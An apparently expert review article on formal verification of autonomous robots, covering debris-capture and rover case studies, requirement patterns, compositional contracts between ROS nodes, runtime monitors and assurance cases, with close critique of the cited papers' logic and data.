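In the simulation, a 500 kg spacecraft with a jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper captured a 9 kg target in weightlessness. The target was modelled on a family of small rocket motors, some of which remain in orbit decades after launch. The arm moved to a point 0.3 m short of the grasp, advanced, closed the gripper and pulled the target back. The run met all the monitored requirements.

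The physical testbed had two industrial robot arms. One represented the spacecraft and moved along a two-metre track. The other held the target and moved as a weightless object would when pushed. In the simulation, fingertip sensors measured the grip force, but on the testbed the gripper's software estimated it from the motor current.

To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues set the grip too low, at 40 newtons, and the target slipped from the fingers during the pull. At about 134 seconds the monitor for grip force reported a violation, as did the one for pulling distance. The test confirms that the monitors can detect a large fault in a quantity they measure directly. But it covered only one fault, and the experiments do not show how the monitors would respond to a subtler one, such as an incorrect force estimate.

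Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. The team placed the camera half a metre from the target by hand, judged the arm's path to the grasp by watching it, and kept the target still before contact by giving it no initial velocity. Keeping the target still left out a hard part of the real task, because the team assumed the simulated spacecraft had already matched the target's rotation. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to tell whether the target is motionless.

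### The two requirements they rewrote

Two monitors also reported violations on the testbed when no fault had been injected. R2.3 required a grip of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which the hardware could not always reach. Farrell and colleagues changed the requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons. R1.9 required a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 metres, but the arm's safety mode enforced a shorter one, so they lowered the minimum to 0.2 metres. (Their discussion gives these distances in centimetres, but their list of requirements and their poster about the study use metres, which is far more plausible for an arm that is drawing in a rocket motor.) With the new limits, the testbed met the requirements.

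Farrell and colleagues argue that the system was so new that nobody could have written detailed requirements for its components without an implementation to examine. This is their answer to the possible objection that they changed the requirements to fit the software. They consider the process useful because the running system exposed faults in the requirements, and the requirements led to changes in the software.

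This answer is persuasive for the grip force. Requiring exactly 180 newtons was a mistake, because it made the gripper use its maximum force every time, when the grip only has to keep the target from slipping. The new minimum of 100 newtons came from experiments with one gripper and one light target, and a heavier motor or a faster pull might need more.

The change to the pulling distance is harder to defend. The arm fell short because of a safety setting on a laboratory robot, which a flight arm might not have. Farrell and colleagues took the new minimum from "similar real case studies", not from what a debris mission needs. If a mission needed 0.3 m to bring the motor clear of some obstacle, an arm could meet the new requirement and still fail. Adjusting requirements like this is normal for a prototype, but once engineers have fitted a limit to what a machine does, meeting that limit is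 no longer independent evidence that the machine is good enough.

### A catalogue of requirement patterns

Farrell has since worked on the requirements problem in two ways. Wang, Farrell and colleagues combined a language model with a verification tool to check requirements written in ordinary English, and tried it on nine systems from Lockheed Martin (*Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*). The other approach gives engineers templates, called patterns, for common kinds of requirement. Earlier research had produced 28 patterns for robots in general, and Etumi, Taylor and Farrell asked whether these were enough for space (*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, 2025).

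They reviewed 30 sources and extracted 116 requirements from 14 of them, on missions such as the Perseverance rover and Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. Of these requirements, 41 fitted an existing pattern and 52 fitted a variant of one, often with an operating mode added, such as "in safe mode". Another 18 led to five new patterns:

| Pattern | Meaning | Requirements |
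|---|---|---|
| Phases | When one phase of a mission is complete, the next begins | 11 |
| Transmit | Once the connections are up, keep sending until all the data has gone | 3 |
| Stay-in-perimeter | During a given action, remain within certain limits | 2 |
| Reconnect | If a connection fails, keep trying until all are restored | 1 |
| Keep-out-zone | During a given action, stay out of certain areas | 1 |

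The remaining five were a variant of Transmit and four that might become patterns if more examples are found. Two of the new patterns are based on only one requirement each, so the sample alone gives them little support. Many of the original sentences were also vague, particularly about timing, so Etumi and colleagues had to infer what the engineers meant.

They showed the new patterns to five experts, from the University of Manchester, an engineering company, NASA, the Japanese space agency JAXA and the Satellite Applications Catapult, a British innovation centre. The Manchester academic, Michael Fisher, was a co-author of the Curiosity study, so the panel was not fully independent. The experts recognised the patterns from their own work, including on nuclear robots and aircraft.

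The discussions also led Etumi and colleagues to correct the Phases pattern by replacing "whenever" with "upon". In FRET, "whenever" applies for as long as a condition is true. If "whenever burnout" requires a spacecraft to be in its separation phase at the next step, the spacecraft cannot leave that phase while burnout stays true. "Upon" avoids this because it applies only when the condition becomes true.

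Etumi and colleagues also wrongly describe their keep-out formula, `□(a → ¬z)`, as stricter than an older pattern, `□(a → □¬z)`, where `a` is the action and `z` means being in the zone. If the action is docking, a robot that docks outside the zone and flies through it an hour later violates the older formula but satisfies the new one. Patterns should help engineers who have less practice with temporal logic than these researchers, provided somebody has checked the patterns. They supply only the form of a requirement, so they would not have helped anyone choose between 100 and 180 newtons.

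The experts asked for many things the patterns lack, including time limits, probabilities and statements about every robot in a swarm. Etumi and colleagues write that FRET can express probabilities but not yet the other two. Almost all the experts also noticed that no pattern dealt with errors or recovery from failure. Likewise, none of the debris study's twenty requirements covers what the arm should do after the target slips from its grip.

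## Combining separate checks into a claim about the whole robot

In both the Curiosity study and the debris study, Farrell and her colleagues checked the parts of a robot separately. However, a robot can fail even when every part meets its own specification. Suppose a rover's planner gives distances in metres, but the node that drives the wheels reads them as feet. Each node could pass all its checks, and the rover would still stop less than a third of the way to its target. To conclude anything about the whole rover, engineers also have to show that each node's output matches the input the next node requires.

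### Contracts between nodes

In 2019 Farrell and colleagues proposed giving every node a contract in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A contract consists of an assumption A about the node's input and a guarantee G about its output:

`A(input) ⇒ ◇G(output)`

A contract states that if a node's input meets an assumption, its output will eventually meet a guarantee. Computer scientists had used contracts like this since the 1980s. Farrell and colleagues wanted to use them to link nodes that engineers had checked by different methods, such as testing for one and proof for another.

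Their example is a planetary rover with four nodes in a line. A vision system feeds a planner, which produces a set of possible plans for reaching the next point of interest. An agent chooses one of the plans, and a hardware interface sends the commands to the rover's motors. The agent's contract is:

- **Assumption:** every plan on offer contains the goal, or `∀p · p ∈ PlanSet ⇒ goal ∈ p`.
- **Guarantee:** the agent chooses a plan from the set, and no other plan in the set is shorter.

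If the planner offers routes of 12, 15 and 20 metres that all contain the goal, the assumption is true and the agent meets its guarantee by choosing the 12-metre route.

Suppose the planner finds no route and returns an empty set. The assumption is still true, because the set contains no plan that lacks the goal. But the guarantee requires the agent to choose a member of the empty set, so no agent could satisfy this contract. Adding `PlanSet ≠ ∅` to the assumption fixes this, but the planner must then guarantee at least one plan, which it cannot do if boulders surround the goal. The contracts therefore need a case for "no route", in which the agent might pick a different goal. The debris study's Dafny model similarly raised a flag if there were no candidate grasps.

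Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, added the first rules for combining contracts. They applied them to a rover with an obstacle detector, a planner and an agent, and concluded that the agent eventually returns the shortest path from the start to the goal. But by their own account, the planner's specification did not include a goal until they refined its contract into a more detailed Event-B model. The contracts alone seem to show only that the agent returns the shortest obstacle-free plan in the set, which may not lead to the goal.

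### A score for confidence

The 2019 paper by Farrell and colleagues also suggested measuring confidence in the whole system by counting which methods engineers might apply to each node:

| Node | Testing | Simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware interface | Yes | Yes | No |

Nine of the twelve entries are "yes", so the score is 75 per cent. The score reflects the view, also found in the book chapter on the Curiosity simulation, that several kinds of check on one node give more confidence than one kind.

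The score is hard to interpret because every entry has the same weight. An afternoon of testing counts as much as a full proof. A rover with three fully checked nodes and an unchecked vision system would also score 75 per cent, although it might drive into a rock. In the 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues note that the least reliable component heavily influences the reliability of the whole system, and an average hides that component. The score also doesn't reflect what the checks found.

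Cardoso and colleagues kept a table of this kind in 2020. It would have given 7 out of 9, but they did not report a percentage. Later work on the method omits the table and leaves confidence to future research, and the 2026 workshop report lists confidence as an open question.

### The developed method

Luckcuck and colleagues turned the proposal into a full method for ROS, which they first posted in 2022 and revised in August 2026. It has five steps:

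1. Engineers simplify the ROS program into a model of its critical nodes. They merge related nodes and leave out those they consider reliable.
2. They write a contract for each node in a new language, the ROS Contract Language (RCL).
3. They combine the contracts, using a set of rules, to derive properties of the whole system.
4. They verify each node against its contract by whatever method suits it.
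5. A tool called VANDA generates monitors from the contracts.

The simplest rule covers nodes in a sequence, numbered 1 to n, with inputs i₁ to iₙ and outputs o₁ to oₙ. It has three premises:

- Every node meets its contract: `A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₁(o₁)`, and so on up to `Aₙ(iₙ) ⇒ ◇Gₙ(oₙ)`.
- Each node's output is the next node's input: `o₁ = i₂`, and so on up to `oₙ₋₁ = iₙ`.
- Each guarantee implies the next assumption: `G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂)`, and so on up to `Gₙ₋₁(oₙ₋₁) ⇒ Aₙ(iₙ)`.

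The conclusion is `A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇Gₙ(oₙ)`. If the first node's assumption holds, the last node's guarantee will eventually hold.

Suppose the planner guarantees a non-empty set of plans that all contain the goal, which is what the repaired agent contract assumes. Then, whenever the planner's own assumption holds, the agent will eventually choose a shortest plan from that set. The confusion between metres and feet would violate the last premise if the contracts mention units.

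When one node's output goes to several others, its guarantee must imply each of their assumptions, and all their guarantees then eventually hold. When several nodes feed into one node, their guarantees together must imply that node's assumption. A rule for loops applies the other rules in turn around the loop.

An RCL contract lists a node's inputs and outputs, the ROS topics that carry them, and the node's assumption and guarantees. VANDA checks the contract's syntax and translates the guarantees into properties for ROSMonitoring, the monitoring tool from the Curiosity study. One guarantee, for example, is that a rover at a waypoint it has not inspected will inspect that waypoint. The monitor checks that at every step the rover is not at the waypoint, has already inspected it, or has the command to inspect it.

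RCL cannot yet express real-time deadlines or uncertainty. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues estimate that contract languages that can capture the uncertainty of autonomous systems are 10 to 20 years away.

### A rover in a nuclear store

Luckcuck and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover, inspecting 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They adapted an existing simulation and added a GWENDOLEN agent like the one in the Curiosity study. As in that study, they assumed the battery always holds enough charge.

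The rover has four requirements. It should inspect each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high ("red"), and it only needs to do so once. If the radiation is too high, it should abandon the mission and return to the entrance. Eventually, it should either have inspected every waypoint or ended the mission because of radiation.

The simplified model has four nodes:

| Node | Guarantee | Method |
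|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It gives a single estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | It reports arrival when the rover is at the point the agent chose | 47 simulated drives |
| Agent | It inspects the waypoints in order and returns to the exit when it should | Model checking with AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | It classifies readings below 120 as green, from 120 to below 250 as orange, and the rest as red | Proof by hand |

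Navigation and the radiation sensor both send their output to the agent, so Luckcuck and colleagues applied the joining rule. The agent's contract assumes only that the radiation status is green, orange or red, which the other contracts ensure. The researchers concluded that if the rover has a single valid position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantees will eventually hold.

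They then argued in words that these guarantees support the four requirements. This last step is incomplete because the guarantees concern the agent's next command, whereas the final requirement concerns a whole mission. Connecting the two requires an argument that covers all the waypoints in turn. The contract also treats orange as dangerous. If waypoint 3 is orange and the rest are green, the agent leaves without inspecting nine waypoints, although none of them is red, which appears to break the first requirement.

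### A contradiction in the agent's contract

The agent's contract has a more serious problem. In English, one guarantee is that the rover returns to the exit if it inspects a waypoint and finds dangerous radiation, or if there are no more waypoints. The logical version requires a return to the exit if waypoint i + 1 does not exist, but it covers every natural number i, not just the rover's current waypoint. Because there is no waypoint 13, choosing i = 12 makes the condition true wherever the rover is, so the formula always requires the rover to return to the exit.

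Another guarantee requires the agent to inspect any waypoint it has reached but not inspected. When the rover arrives at waypoint 4, its one command would therefore have to be both "inspect waypoint 4" and "move to the exit", which no agent can do. Making i the current waypoint would remove the conflict except at waypoint 12, or when the radiation status is already orange or red. The requirement to return to the exit should also apply only after the inspection, as the English version seems to mean.

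The model checking did not expose the contradiction because AJPF cannot read RCL contracts. Luckcuck and colleagues translated the guarantees by hand into temporal logic and put ◇ before each action, which allows the agent to inspect a waypoint now and go to the exit later. The translated properties are sensible and the agent satisfies them, but the joining rule has the original contract as a premise, and the agent cannot satisfy that contract.

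They did catch a different weakness in their translation: the agent's `inspect` action does not specify a waypoint. An agent that skipped waypoint 4 would satisfy the property for waypoint 4 as soon as it inspected waypoint 5, so they added properties about which waypoints the agent believes it has inspected.

Farrell and her colleagues also modelled the agent in Dafny to show that engineers can replace one version of a node with another. This version's post-condition requires the agent to issue a command to move to some waypoint after a safe inspection, but not necessarily the next one. An agent that jumped from waypoint 3 to waypoint 9 would satisfy the post-condition but break the contract. Comparing the two specifications by eye evidently doesn't guarantee that the versions are interchangeable.

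### The drives and the monitors

To test navigation, Luckcuck and colleagues sent the simulated rover to random points and measured how far from each target it stopped. The average was 21.4 centimetres. They had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres, so they judged that the node met its contract. However, the worst drive ended 43 centimetres from its target. Even if the tolerance applies separately to each of the two coordinates, it allows an error of only about 35 centimetres, so at least one drive failed. (They give the standard deviation as 4 millimetres, which is impossible with individual results of 8 and 43 centimetres. Four centimetres would fit.)

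The monitors added a negligible delay, averaged over 30 runs. In the runs that Luckcuck and colleagues plotted, the rover found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door. They report no violations and no injected faults, so the experiment does not show that the monitors catch errors. The debris study gives better evidence that monitors of this kind work, because its monitor reported a deliberately weak grip.

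### Objections to the rules

Engineers must apply the rules by hand, and Luckcuck and colleagues hope to automate this with a theorem prover. A prover would be especially useful if it also checked for self-contradictory contracts. Luckcuck and colleagues omit the proofs that the rules are sound because they consider the rules "simple and therefore transparently sound".

This is nearly right for the sequence rule, but the contracts have to hold at every moment, not just at the start. If the second node meets its contract for one minute and then freezes, and the first node delivers its output after two minutes, the second node's guarantee may never hold. Each contract therefore needs a □ in front of it. Luckcuck and colleagues probably intend this, since they describe nodes that process continuing streams of data, but the printed rules do not include the □, and a written proof would have made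 the condition explicit.

The rules also exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. Without this restriction, two nodes could each rely on the other to behave correctly, and both could fail. The data in the nuclear store does flow in a loop, however, because the agent's commands affect the position and radiation reports it receives next. The derivation covers one pass through this loop. Luckcuck and colleagues plan to look at existing techniques for circular reasoning.

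Joining nodes also requires assuming that a node's outputs persist once it has produced them. Otherwise, a position report might disappear before the matching radiation report arrived. Luckcuck and colleagues leave it to users to prevent this. But if a position report persists, the position might no longer be correct when the agent uses it.

VANDA monitors guarantees but not assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that a node's assumption normally follows from the guarantees of the nodes that feed it, so monitoring both would waste computing time. This reasoning works well for links between nodes, but it does not cover assumptions about the outside world. For example, the radiation sensor's contract assumes that readings are not negative. If a faulty sensor gave a reading of −6, the program in the hand proof would classify it as green, and the rover would carry on. The sensor's monitor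 would not report a violation, because no guarantee covers negative readings. The Curiosity study's monitors did check for them. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that assumptions about the outside world may need their own monitors and propose adding them.

To see how widely the method applies, Farrell and her colleagues reviewed 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that it would suit the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar parts, which the method's rules cannot handle.

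### The 2021 inspection rover

Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, a study with researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center. They began with requirements for the whole rover and checked whether the contracts of its components implied them. Their rover explores an indoor grid, visits places hotter than expected and recharges when necessary. They analysed 25 hazards and wrote the resulting 28 requirements in FRET. The three main requirements were those from Farrell's slides, about the battery, obstacles and points of interest, which in this study are the hot spots.

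The model checker Kind2 proved the battery requirement in about four seconds on a 5 × 5 grid. Proving that the rover would visit every hot spot was much harder, because it involves a loop between the components that choose a route and those that carry it out. Bourbouh and colleagues report on their poster that this check took about nine hours on a 4 × 4 grid and had not finished after two days on a 5 × 5 grid. They could not check the collision requirement for the whole rover because they had no model of its vision system.

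For the planner, they turned to proof in Event-B, which works for a grid of any size. They proved that no plan passes through an obstacle and that the rover chooses the shortest plan. This required a more abstract model, and Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that verifying it instead of the original design may have lost some accuracy. The Event-B proofs also cover only the planner, so nobody proved that the rover visits every hot spot on a grid larger than 4 × 4.

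Luckcuck and colleagues later applied their own rules to the same rover. They could derive that it recharges fully when required, but not that it never runs out of battery. They explain that the NASA tools start from a stated requirement, while their rules derive whatever follows from the components, which might reveal unexpected behaviour. A more basic reason is that the rules lead to conclusions with ◇ ("eventually"), whereas "never runs out of battery" needs □ ("always"). Knowing that the rover eventually recharges does not rule out its battery running out first. This limit is significant for space robots because many of their most important requirements are about what must never happen.

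### An argument in place of a theorem

Bourbouh and colleagues combined their results in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. For the battery requirement, the argument uses the model-checking result but also relies on three supporting claims: that the formal requirement matches the English one, that the tools are trustworthy, and that the different models describe the same design. People reviewed the models by hand where no tool could check that they agreed.

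An assurance case can include results that no common logic connects, such as a test of whether the rover estimates its position correctly. It also shows which links are weak, because each link needs its own claim and evidence. But a reviewer can miss a mismatch that a formal proof would reveal. Bourbouh and colleagues say that building the argument was largely ad hoc and required close cooperation between experts in assurance and formal methods.

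Engineers also have to revise the argument whenever the design changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes automating part of this work. Its software turns the results of two model checkers into evidence for an assurance case and regenerates the evidence when the models or results change. The example is again a robot that inspects a nuclear site.
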